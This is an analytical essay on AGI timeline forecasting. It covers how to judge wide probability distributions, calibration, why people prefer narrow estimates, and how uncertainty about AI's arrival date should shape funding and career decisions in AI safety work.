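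|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | 1.3 times or more |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | about two thirds | 8 times |

Karnofsky concludes that there is no enormous burden of proof. The odds for 2060 and 2100 need support, but evidence that is seven or eight times as likely if AI arrives by then as if it doesn't would be enough. Several modest pieces of evidence could together be that strong, provided they are independent of one another.

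Karnofsky also considers less favourable starting points. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and AI of this kind might make it grow by 100% a year or more. He thinks this is a reasonable ground for scepticism, especially about arrival by 2036. But growth sped up over the longer run of history, and one projection of that trend has growth becoming explosive between 2043 and 2065. He warns against relying heavily on the projection and uses it only to show that rapid change would not be unprecedented.

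Karnofsky's further claim, that this could be the most important century in history, needs much stronger evidence. If humanity launches a civilisation across the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, the chance that any given century matters most for that outcome is about one in 1,000. Karnofsky's estimate was 15% to 30%, more than a hundred times higher. Someone might reasonably find that claim too wild and still accept his dates for AGI, because AGI could arrive this century without having such consequences.

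### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, but that when nobody knows the date, the answer is sometimes "soon". As an example, he says that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, "sort of qualifies as an AGI". GPT-4 didn't match people in virtually all domains, so it was not AGI in the sense used here, but AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

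Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution. Cowen thought that a period of radical change was about to begin, and he did not argue that powerful AI was far away. He thought that nobody could foresee where the change would lead, but that the good would probably outweigh a large amount of bad. He compared AI to the printing press, whose effects nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw, and thought that people who predicted disaster from AI overestimated how predictable its effects were. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the end of humanity.

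Alexander objects that listing many possible outcomes does not show that disaster is unlikely. If a 100-mile-long alien ship approached Earth, we could think of dozens of reasons for its visit, and perhaps only one would be to kill everyone. That would not make the chance one in several dozen, because the reasons are not equally likely and we could lengthen the list at will. Extinction also covers many scenarios. If thirty of a hundred equally likely scenarios ended in disaster, the chance of disaster would be 30%, even though each scenario had only a 1% chance.

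If someone spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next century, there is a 30% chance that it arrives in the next 30 years. Each single year has only a 1% chance, which makes it easy to conclude mistakenly that AGI is unlikely soon.

But Cowen's case rests on more than agnosticism. He supported AI safety work and had funded some of it. He also argued that the stable world of recent decades was ending anyway, so people who rejected AI would face radical uncertainty without AI's benefits. This argument is about what to do when every option is uncertain, and pointing out the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy does not answer it.

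Alexander's own rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This is reasonable for a single statement, but it can't be a general rule for dates. Someone could be totally uncertain whether AGI will first arrive in the next ten years, the ten years after that, or the ten years after those. AGI can first arrive in only one of these decades, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but giving each of them 50% would make a total of 150%.

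## Do such wide ranges say anything?

Forecasters have only 100% probability to divide among the possible dates, so even a very wide distribution makes some dates less likely than others. Such a distribution might still give a decision-maker almost no information. If AGI had arrived in 2020, MIRI's authors could have said they had allowed for it, and they could say the same if it arrives in 2150, so a critic may reasonably ask what result would have shown them to be wrong.

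The charge is easier to judge once we work out which forecasts their statements rule out.

### What the 2012 and 2013 statements exclude

The 2012 chapter rules out very little. It puts the chance of AGI by 2100 above 10%, but it warns only against being 90% confident that AGI will arrive within the next decade. Even if we extend that warning to the whole century, which makes it stricter, the chance of AGI by 2100 could be anywhere between 10% and 90%, so people who put it at 15% and at 85% could both agree with the chapter.

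Muehlhauser's 2013 essay set two bounds, at 30 and 100 years, by warning against confidence in an earlier or a later date. Let F(t) be the probability, judged in 2013, that AGI arrives within t years, and let c be the probability at which someone counts as confident. The bounds are then

F(30) < c and F(100) > 1 − c

"Confident" has no exact meaning, so the table applies two readings, 70% and 90%, to five log-normal distributions for the time from 2013 until AGI. If it means 70%, the chance of AGI by 2043 must be below 70% and the chance by 2113 above 30%. If it means 90%, the chance by 2043 must be below 90% and the chance by 2113 above 10%.

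| Median | 80% interval | AGI by 2043 | AGI after 2113 | If "confident" means 70% | If "confident" means 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2013 to 2293 | 69% | 18% | Passes | Passes |
| 2020 | 2014 to 2083 | 79% | 7% | Fails | Passes |
| 2200 | 2050 to 2948 | 7% | 69% | Passes | Passes |
| 2030 | 2024 to 2039 | 96% | Practically zero | Fails | Fails |
| 2400 | 2207 to 2787 | Practically zero | 99% | Fails | Fails |

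Forecasts with medians as far apart as 2020 and 2200 can both pass. To pass at 70%, the forecaster with a median of 2020 has to hold an unusual view, with half the probability before 2020, at least 30% after 2043, and so no more than 20% in between. Someone might believe this if they thought AGI needed a single insight that would come either very soon or not for a long time. The narrow forecast centred on 2030 and the confident forecast that AGI is several centuries away fail on both readings.

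A narrow distribution can satisfy both bounds. A forecaster who was certain in 2013 that AGI would arrive in 2075 would meet them, since 2075 was more than 30 and less than 100 years away. Muehlhauser's evidence about expert prediction does count heavily against such certainty. A wide distribution can also fail. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years would give AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2113, and would narrowly fail even on the 90% reading.

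Few groups of experts fell outside the bounds. Grace's notes in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* list seven surveys that give 10%, 50% and 90% dates. If probability rises steadily between those dates, all seven pass on both readings, though some individuals may have been very confident even if their group's median answers were not. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered in the past twenty years. Many answered about 5%, which Grace notes implies a wait of about 200 years. Someone confident in that figure would have broken the 100-year bound.

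A serious estimate can also be too confident under one reading and acceptable under another. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, which leaves nearly 80% for dates after 2113 or never. That exceeds a 70% limit on confidence but not a 90% one.

The statements exclude Simon's kind of forecast and the belief that AGI is safely centuries off, but they give hardly any guidance to people whose views fall in between.

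### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated, meaning right as often as claimed, and still be of no use. Statisticians therefore also judge forecasts by their sharpness, which is how narrowly they concentrate probability. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on what happens. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

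They use a simulation of 10,000 forecasts to show why calibration is not enough. We can think of each as a forecast of one day's temperature, measured from the long-run average. The computer first draws the state of the atmosphere from a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of one, then draws the temperature from another bell curve with the same variance, centred on that state. An ideal forecaster sees the state and forecasts the second bell curve. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and forecasts the same bell curve every day, centred on zero with a variance of two.

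Gneiting and colleagues test calibration by recording how much probability each forecaster gave to temperatures below the actual one. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The climatological forecaster and the ideal forecaster both pass. The climatological forecaster's 80% interval is only about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's, but it never changes, so it can't help anyone decide whether to take a coat today.

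The coin model of AGI resembles the climatological forecast because it ignores the current state of the research. Someone who applied such a model to hundreds of technologies might be well calibrated but still couldn't tell which ones were close to arriving.

Calibration gives some protection against forecasters who widen their ranges merely to be safe. If a forecaster's 80% intervals always ran from tomorrow to the end of time, they would contain the truth every time, when they should do so only four times in five. That forecaster would be badly calibrated, in the opposite direction from Alpert and Raiffa's students, whose intervals were too narrow.

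By this standard, a wide distribution is a good forecast if nobody could have made a narrower one that stayed calibrated. This states MIRI's position much better than "we don't know" does, because it could be false. It would have been false in 2013 if an available trend or theory had supported a narrower range. Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey of forecasting methods was in effect a search for such a trend or theory.

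The test of Gneiting and colleagues doesn't work on a single event because it needs a long series of forecasts and outcomes. Even then it can mislead. In another of their examples, a forecaster passes each task at random to one of three students. One guesses too high, one guesses too low, and one gives too wide a range. Their combined record looks almost perfectly calibrated, although none of the forecasts is right. If people forecasting AI have opposite biases, their pooled forecasts could look well calibrated for the same reason.

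### Why people prefer narrow answers

Psychologists have found that people often prefer a narrow answer that misses the truth to a wider one that contains it. This may explain why the press articles Muehlhauser answered gave single dates, even if wide distributions were the best available in 2013.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates by preference. In one experiment, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They were told the correct answer was 159. According to Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, 90% thought the narrow estimate was better, even though only the wide one contained 159.

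This preference was defensible, because someone who needed a single number would have done slightly better with the narrow range. Its midpoint is 145, 14 away from the truth, while the midpoint of the wide range is 175, 16 away. Yaniv and Foster explain the results as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by dividing the midpoint's error by the range's width, which gives 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 0.06 for the wide one. The narrow estimate was far less accurate by this measure, but in their account people preferred it because it was more informative.

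People who give estimates seem to know what their listeners want. In the 1997 study, 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked, and chose how precise to be. Another 43 people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The second group's ranges should have been much wider, but they were not statistically significantly wider. They contained the truth 43% of the time, and the typical participant would have had to make them 17 times wider to reach 95%.

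Part of what psychologists call overconfidence may be a habit of conversation. When asked for a range that is almost certain to contain the answer, people may give the narrower, more informative range they would offer a friend. Narrow ranges are then weaker evidence of overconfident beliefs. But this doesn't make a narrow range for AGI more trustworthy, because a range narrowed to be helpful is just as likely to miss the true date as one narrowed by overconfidence.

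The same experiments are evidence that wide ranges can be informative. Participants' errors were larger when their ranges were wider, with an average correlation between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three studies. A listener could therefore learn from a wide range that the speaker might be far off. When an informed person gives a century-wide range for AGI, someone who had planned around 2040 learns something from its width.

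Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward an informative answer immediately but can reward accuracy only once the truth is known. That delay is short for most questions, but a writer who names a date for AGI thirty years away gets attention at once and may never have to answer for it if the date is wrong.

The conflict between precision and confidence is worse for people who know very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with moderate knowledge can usually give a usefully precise answer that they are confident in. People with little knowledge can't, and they often gave a precise answer they weren't confident in, although they were free to give a vaguer one. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid the choice. Much public discussion of AGI has the same two kinds of answer, an exact year or a refusal to guess. A probability distribution lets people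 avoid both, but it is harder to read.

### Should anyone use such probabilities?

A deeper objection is that probabilities of this sort, wide or narrow, should not inform policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They discuss the chance that AI causes human extinction, so their argument has to be adapted before it applies to the date of AGI.

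They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the expert forecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

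A good track record can't settle the matter, because it hardly shows whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule.

These arguments are weaker when applied to AGI arrival dates. Forecasters can compare AGI with past cases, as Davidson did, although his range for the first-trial probability still spanned a factor of ten. The difficulty with tiny risks also mostly doesn't apply. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within thirty years, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 50%. It would take about two dozen independent questions of this kind to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. But each question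 would take thirty years to settle, so the scores would arrive too late to help.

The lack of a theory is as serious a problem for forecasting AGI's arrival as for forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts that assume, as Cotra's did in 2020, that AGI will need about as much computation as the brain. They also object that forecasters make AGI easier to predict by defining it more narrowly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that, with this definition, it meant little for policy.

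They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess that reasonable people can reject is not one. This is a strong argument against banning open AI models based on someone's probability distribution. It is much weaker against MIRI in 2013, which mainly wanted researchers and donors to take the possibility of early AGI seriously.

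Numerical probabilities seem more likely to mislead officials who produce them than those who read them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

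In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that should help whichever forecast about AI proves right, including early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Their reasons again come mainly from disputes about risk, though the essay also covers timing. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and call this the median outcome. They give no probabilities, but calling it the median implies that faster and slower change are about equally likely.

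### Can anyone list the possible outcomes?

Even a very rough probability has to be assigned to an identified event. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list all the harms advanced AI might cause, and that in this situation "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning." They consider this worse than the uncertainty the economist Frank Knight described, in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities.

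They still propose using numbers. One group would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and insurance underwriters would repeatedly estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

The objection largely fails for dates. AGI will arrive by 2043, between 2043 and 2113, or later, or never, and these options cover every possibility. But nobody can list all the ways in which AGI might come about or be delayed. A forecaster who builds a distribution from known speed bumps and accelerators will leave out the unknown ones, so the distribution will probably be too narrow.

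The list of dates is complete only if people agree on what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses the objection that AGI is not a single threshold, because AI is far better at some tasks than at others. The report answers that "all tasks at the level of a human expert" is still a coherent definition. But this definition makes progress hard to judge, since a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

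The definition of the event can change the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound similar, but the gap between their dates covers almost the whole span between Muehlhauser's bounds of 2043 and 2113.

### How far the defence goes

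The best defence of a wide distribution is that it contradicts the confident ones. In 2013 the formula 57/(57 + t) gave a 34% chance of success within 30 years, while the narrow forecast centred on 2030 gave 96%. If both were about AGI, someone who believed the formula should have been glad to bet at even odds against AGI by 2043, and someone who believed the narrow forecast should have been glad to take the other side. Since the two forecasts imply opposite bets, they can't both be empty. The wide forecast could also turn out to be the worse one, because if AGI does arrive in the 2030s, the narrow one will have been much closer to the truth.

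Someone who rejects probabilities altogether still has to act, and the action may make sense only at some probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, with caution, policies that promote competition and open AI models. They accept that these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Suppose the policies do one unit of good in the normal case and ten units of harm in the other. They are worth adopting only if the chance of the harmful case is below 1/11, or about 9%. In a related comment on the 2024 essay, a reader questions how its authors can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable.

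This reply is weaker than its supporters tend to assume. The 9% limit depends on the harm being ten times as large as the good. If the harm is twice as large, the limit is 33%, and if it is a hundred times as large, the limit is about 1%. Nobody knows these quantities either, so we can't infer a definite probability from the choice. We can't infer any probability from the choice of a policy that is worth having at every probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such policies need no forecast.

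The defence also works only against people who are confident. On the illustrative intervals used earlier, Yudkowsky would have given a 61% chance of an intelligence explosion within 30 years, and Shulman 23%. Both forecasts would satisfy Muehlhauser's bounds if we applied them to that event. The case for wide uncertainty gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other, so anyone whose plans depend on whether the chance is nearer 61% or 23% would need a further argument.

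## Which decisions change when the date is so uncertain?

Some plans are worth carrying out whether the chance of AGI within 30 years is 61% or 23%, but others make sense only at one of those figures. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in their 2012 chapter that uncertainty is no "get out of prediction free" card, because deciding whether to fund AI safety research already implies a prediction about the date.

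They cited Bostrom's *Technological revolutions* (2007) for this point. That essay discusses how to judge new technologies when nobody can predict their long-term effects. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom had suggested imagining how today's methods of assessing technology would have worked in the past. Gutenberg's press contributed to the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and centuries later an improved version printed *Mein Kampf*. An official in 1448 could hardly have foreseen any of this, but would still have had to choose whether to encourage the press, restrict it or leave it alone. Bostrom thought such comparisons might make people more modest about prediction and more interested in the institutions that gather information and make decisions.

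We can infer little about when someone expects AGI from a funding decision alone, since they might decline because they think the research would fail whatever the date. We can infer more once we know what the options are worth.

### A slow project and a quick one

A hypothetical funder in 2013 can afford only one of two projects. The slow project, perhaps founding a new field of research, is worth 10 if AGI arrives more than 20 years later. The quick project, perhaps a set of practical safeguards, is worth 8.5 if AGI arrives more than five years later. Each project is worth nothing if AGI arrives sooner, so its expected value is its full value multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives late enough.

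The table gives these expected values for three distributions, each with a median of 57 years. The first is the heavy-tailed distribution that the coin model produces, applied here to AGI itself. The last column is for a funder who waits ten years before starting the quick project.

| Distribution | Slow project | Quick project | Quick project, started ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57/(57 + t) | 7.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
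| Exponential | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 20 years | 9.7 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

The quick project is better under 57/(57 + t), but the slow one is clearly better under the normal distribution, so a funder who knew only the median date could not choose between them. This supports Fallenstein and Mennen's advice to put more emphasis on short-term strategies.

What happens after the twentieth year makes no difference to the choice, because both projects have paid off by then. What happens in the first five years makes no difference either, because both would be too late. Everything depends on the years in between. If S(t) is the chance that AGI takes more than t years, the slow project is better when

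10 × S(20) > 8.5 × S(5)

or when S(20)/S(5) is above 0.85. In other words, if AGI has not arrived after five years, the chance that it arrives in the next fifteen has to be below 15%. That chance is 19% with 57/(57 + t), 17% with the exponential distribution and 3% with the normal one. A funder who agrees with the values of 10 and 8.5 and still picks the slow project is therefore making a prediction, as the 2012 chapter claimed, even if the funder never states a date.

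The exponential distribution also favours the quick project, because the result here depends on the chance of early arrival, not on the heavy tail. The choice changes with the distribution only because the projects are nearly equal in value. With all three distributions, the slow project would be the better choice if it were worth 11 instead of 10, and the quick project would be better if the slow one were worth 8.5. The heavy-tailed and normal distributions lead to different choices only when the slow project is worth between about 8.7 and 10.6. Funders often face options that differ in value by much more than that, and then they don't need to know the shape of the distribution.

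### Whether to start at all

If the funder could instead spend the money on something unrelated to AI that was worth 3, both projects would still be worth far more with every distribution in the table. The quick project would be the worse use of the money only if AGI had at least about a 65% chance of arriving within five years, and hardly anyone in 2013 thought it was that close. The funder should therefore start one of the projects, and people who disagree about the shape of the distribution can agree on this.

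The same is true of starting the quick project now instead of in ten years, if the work would be equally good at either time. Waiting loses 14% of the project's expected value under 57/(57 + t) and about 1% under the normal distribution. But people may know more about AI in ten years and so do the work better. An improvement of 2% would be enough to justify waiting under the normal distribution, while about 16% would be needed under 57/(57 + t). So it can be right to start some kinds of work immediately but not others.

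### Was the date a distraction?

Yudkowsky called trying to time the intelligence explosion "a huge distraction". A reader objected that the date affected how to divide resources between MIRI and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught rational thinking. Training people who may later do useful work usually takes longer than doing some of that work directly, so an early date would be a reason to give MIRI a larger share.

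The slow and quick projects show why Yudkowsky and Shulman each had a point. Suppose that in 2013 their median estimates of the time until AGI were 22 and 67 years, respectively, and that each had an 80% interval from a quarter of his median to four times it, as in the earlier illustration.

| Distribution | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, median 22 years | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Shulman, median 67 years | 8.7 | 8.4 |
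| Average of the two | 7.0 | 8.1 |

Yudkowsky would choose the quick project and Shulman the slow one, even though both had very wide distributions over AGI's arrival date. So the date can still affect how people should divide their resources.

But finding out which of them was right would help a funder very little. A funder who trusts them equally should choose the quick project, which has an expected value of 8.1. Learning whose distribution was correct before choosing would raise the expected value to only 8.2, because the quick project is almost as good as the slow one even on Shulman's view. The gain is largest when the slow project is worth about 11.5, which makes the choice as close as possible, but even then it is only about 10%.

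These figures would differ for other projects, but they support Yudkowsky's reluctance to spend much time on the question, especially since he doubted that research could answer it. They don't support keeping an existing estimate private. The reader had asked only for the calculation behind his median. Sharing it would have taken him little effort and might have helped others decide what to fund.

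### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated 3 July 2014, Toby Ord considered how the value of different kinds of work depends on when people do it. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including AI.

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discover that a different part of the problem was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. They could have achieved more by waiting until the problem was clearer.

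Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Ord gives four reasons for this:

- **Course setting.** A movement that is heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, before it puts more resources into the wrong work.
- **Self-improvement.** People who get a degree early in their careers have more years in which to use it, and organisations benefit in the same way from becoming more efficient.
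- **Growth.** Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. An hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too quickly may lose its original values or collapse.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in stages, much as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

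He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. He therefore recommended focusing on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then on direct research. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real, make the subject academically respectable and attract supporters.

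If Ord was right about the factor of ten, it matters much more than the shape of the distribution, because a tenfold improvement from waiting would easily outweigh the 14% loss in the example above. But the factor was a rough guess, and it was meant only for research that might turn out to address the wrong problem.

Ord's schedule also relied heavily on median dates. He cited a survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, and the leading researchers gave 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was about 25 to 35 years away. But a median of 2040 leaves a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives sooner. The surveys that Bostrom combined had the same median and a 10% date of 2022. If the probability rose steadily between those two dates, the chance of human-level AI by 2034, twenty years after Ord wrote, was 37%. Anyone who left all direct research until the second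 or third decade would have been taking a large risk.

### How long to let money grow

Ord's example of investment leads to a simple rule. If money is useful only when someone spends it before AGI arrives, a funder should let it grow for as long as its growth rate is above the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year. If it grows by 3% a year, the expected value of a dollar that the funder spends after t years is

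1.03ᵗ × S(t)

With the normal distribution from the first example, the hazard rate starts near zero and rises to about 3% after 50 years, so the funder should spend the money then.

If the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years is 57/(57 + t), the hazard rate is only 1.7% in the first year and falls after that. The funder would always do better, on average, by waiting longer, so a funder who followed the rule strictly would never spend anything. Waiting 50 years multiplies the expected value of a dollar by 2.3, waiting 100 years by 7 and waiting 200 years by 82, although after 200 years there is a 78% chance that AGI has already come and the money has had no effect.

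This is the opposite of Fallenstein and Mennen's advice, although it comes from the same distribution. The chance of an early arrival is a reason to prefer quick projects, but the long tail also justifies patience with anything that keeps growing. The example shows that a heavy tail doesn't always favour haste, even though its conclusion that one should never spend is absurd. That conclusion depends on growth never stopping and on the last dollar doing as much good as the first, whereas Ord expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest.

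### Planning with a median of 2038

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, which gives his own distribution. He forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126 (3 to 100 years away). He chose this event because he sees it as the deadline for most plans. It could come later than AGI, since it requires AI to be changing the world as well as matching people's abilities.

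MIRI's writers argued for a wide distribution because no forecasting method could narrow the date. Ord argues for one mainly because well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow distribution has to believe that those who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, even though in a disagreement between equals the other person is right half the time.

He uses Kokotajlo's distribution to show why planning for a single date is a mistake. The distribution gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top human experts arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that works only if AI arrives then would fail about two times in three.

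Ord thinks policymakers commonly make two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts consider that outcome credible too. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord expects it to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible.

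In a July 2026 interview, Ord extended the comparison to show what the mayor should do. If the volcano may erupt within a year, there is no time to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. If the eruption may be ten years away, the town should also start on the earthworks, because otherwise it would waste the time it has. Ord thinks governments in particular pay too little attention to early dates.

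He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on an early date. He can't be sure, since nobody can easily see all their work.

### What a slow project loses

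Ord lists several projects that usually take years to produce results, including writing a book, founding an organisation and completing a PhD. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time it takes to write, publish and reach readers. Since he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

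This is a useful correction to the idea that projects that take more than a year or two are pointless, but 80% is probably too high for some books. If a book's main effect is to inspire people to change careers, those people may need another five years to do anything useful. On Ord's distribution, transformative AI has roughly a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, so such a book would keep only about 60% of its value.

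Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so they shouldn't abandon it because it loses 20% or 40% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time, after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early and for AI safety being more neglected now than it will be later.

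Ord also gives examples from his own life. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Both projects had time to succeed, but he picked them as examples afterwards and began them when AGI seemed further away. They are therefore weak evidence that similar projects will succeed, and a weaker argument than the probabilities.

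In the interview, he said that people often choose a plan to avoid regret, imagining how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete overnight. But the chance of feeling foolish is already part of the calculation, and a plan with a 20% chance of failure can still be the best one.

A high chance of early arrival is a stronger reason to hurry when the resource is money. A 20% chance over five years is about 4.4% a year. That is higher than the 3% return in the investment example, so a funder with Ord's distribution would do better to spend soon. A movement that grows by more than 10% a year would still gain from waiting.

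Slow projects also need to suit a world that may have changed by the time they finish. Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be leading the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed public opinion about AI. He therefore advises people not to tailor everything to today's politics or give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now. He also warns against making claims that will discredit them if AI takes longer.

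### Should most people prepare for an early arrival?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, for three main reasons. He thinks early arrival is fairly likely, with a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks the same effort does more good if AI arrives early, because fewer people are working on the problem, the risk is greater and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

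Greenblatt says that taking other people's views into account widens his distribution a bit and makes his median later, but hardly affects what he recommends. If he is right, a wider distribution should change people's plans very little.

A simple model shows how his three reasons fit together. Let p be the chance that AI arrives early, before a slow project can pay off. Let k be the number of times more good a quick project does if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. If AI arrives late, suppose the slow project does M times as much good as the quick one. The quick project is the better choice when

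pk + (1 − p) > (1 − p)M

which means that k has to be greater than (1 − p)(M − 1)/p. The table shows how large k has to be, using Ord's 20% and Greenblatt's 50% for the chance of early arrival within five years.

| Slow project's advantage if AI arrives late (M) | k needed if p is 20% | k needed if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 times | 8 | 2 |
| 10 times | 36 | 9 |

If quick work transfers well, as Greenblatt claims, then M is usually small. In the first row, the quick project is the better choice at his probability even if it does somewhat less good in the early case. Ord's examples are in the lower rows. He said in the interview that the chance of AI arriving first might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but that this wouldn't matter if the project was otherwise 10 or 100 times as valuable.

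Ord accepts that work has special advantages if AI arrives early. He writes that the present neglect of AI safety can matter more than the chance that a slow project comes too late. But he rejects the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. So the two men disagree mainly about the chance of early arrival and about how often a slow project is many times better than any quick one. Their disagreement about early arrival may come partly from their definitions, since AI could automate AI research some years before it transforms the world.

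Greenblatt and Ord don't need to disagree about very late dates. For a project that takes five to ten years, it makes no difference whether AI arrives in 2045 or 2126. Greenblatt is right that the far end of Ord's distribution should have little effect on decisions, but Ord's advice depends on the large probability that AI arrives just after the next five or ten years.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay also objected to the claim that quick work transfers well. The commenter argued that Anthropic and other companies have used the possibility of early AI to justify building more powerful systems themselves, in the hope of doing it safely. If AI would otherwise have come late, that response makes things worse. The objection is a good reason to look at the side effects of a particular project, but it doesn't count against most safety research.

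### Who has more leverage, and when?

MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether leverage is generally higher if AI arrives early. Their Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as rough, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and they estimate that the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. They expect a slower transition in 2035 to give institutions more time to respond and to make it harder for a few people to seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

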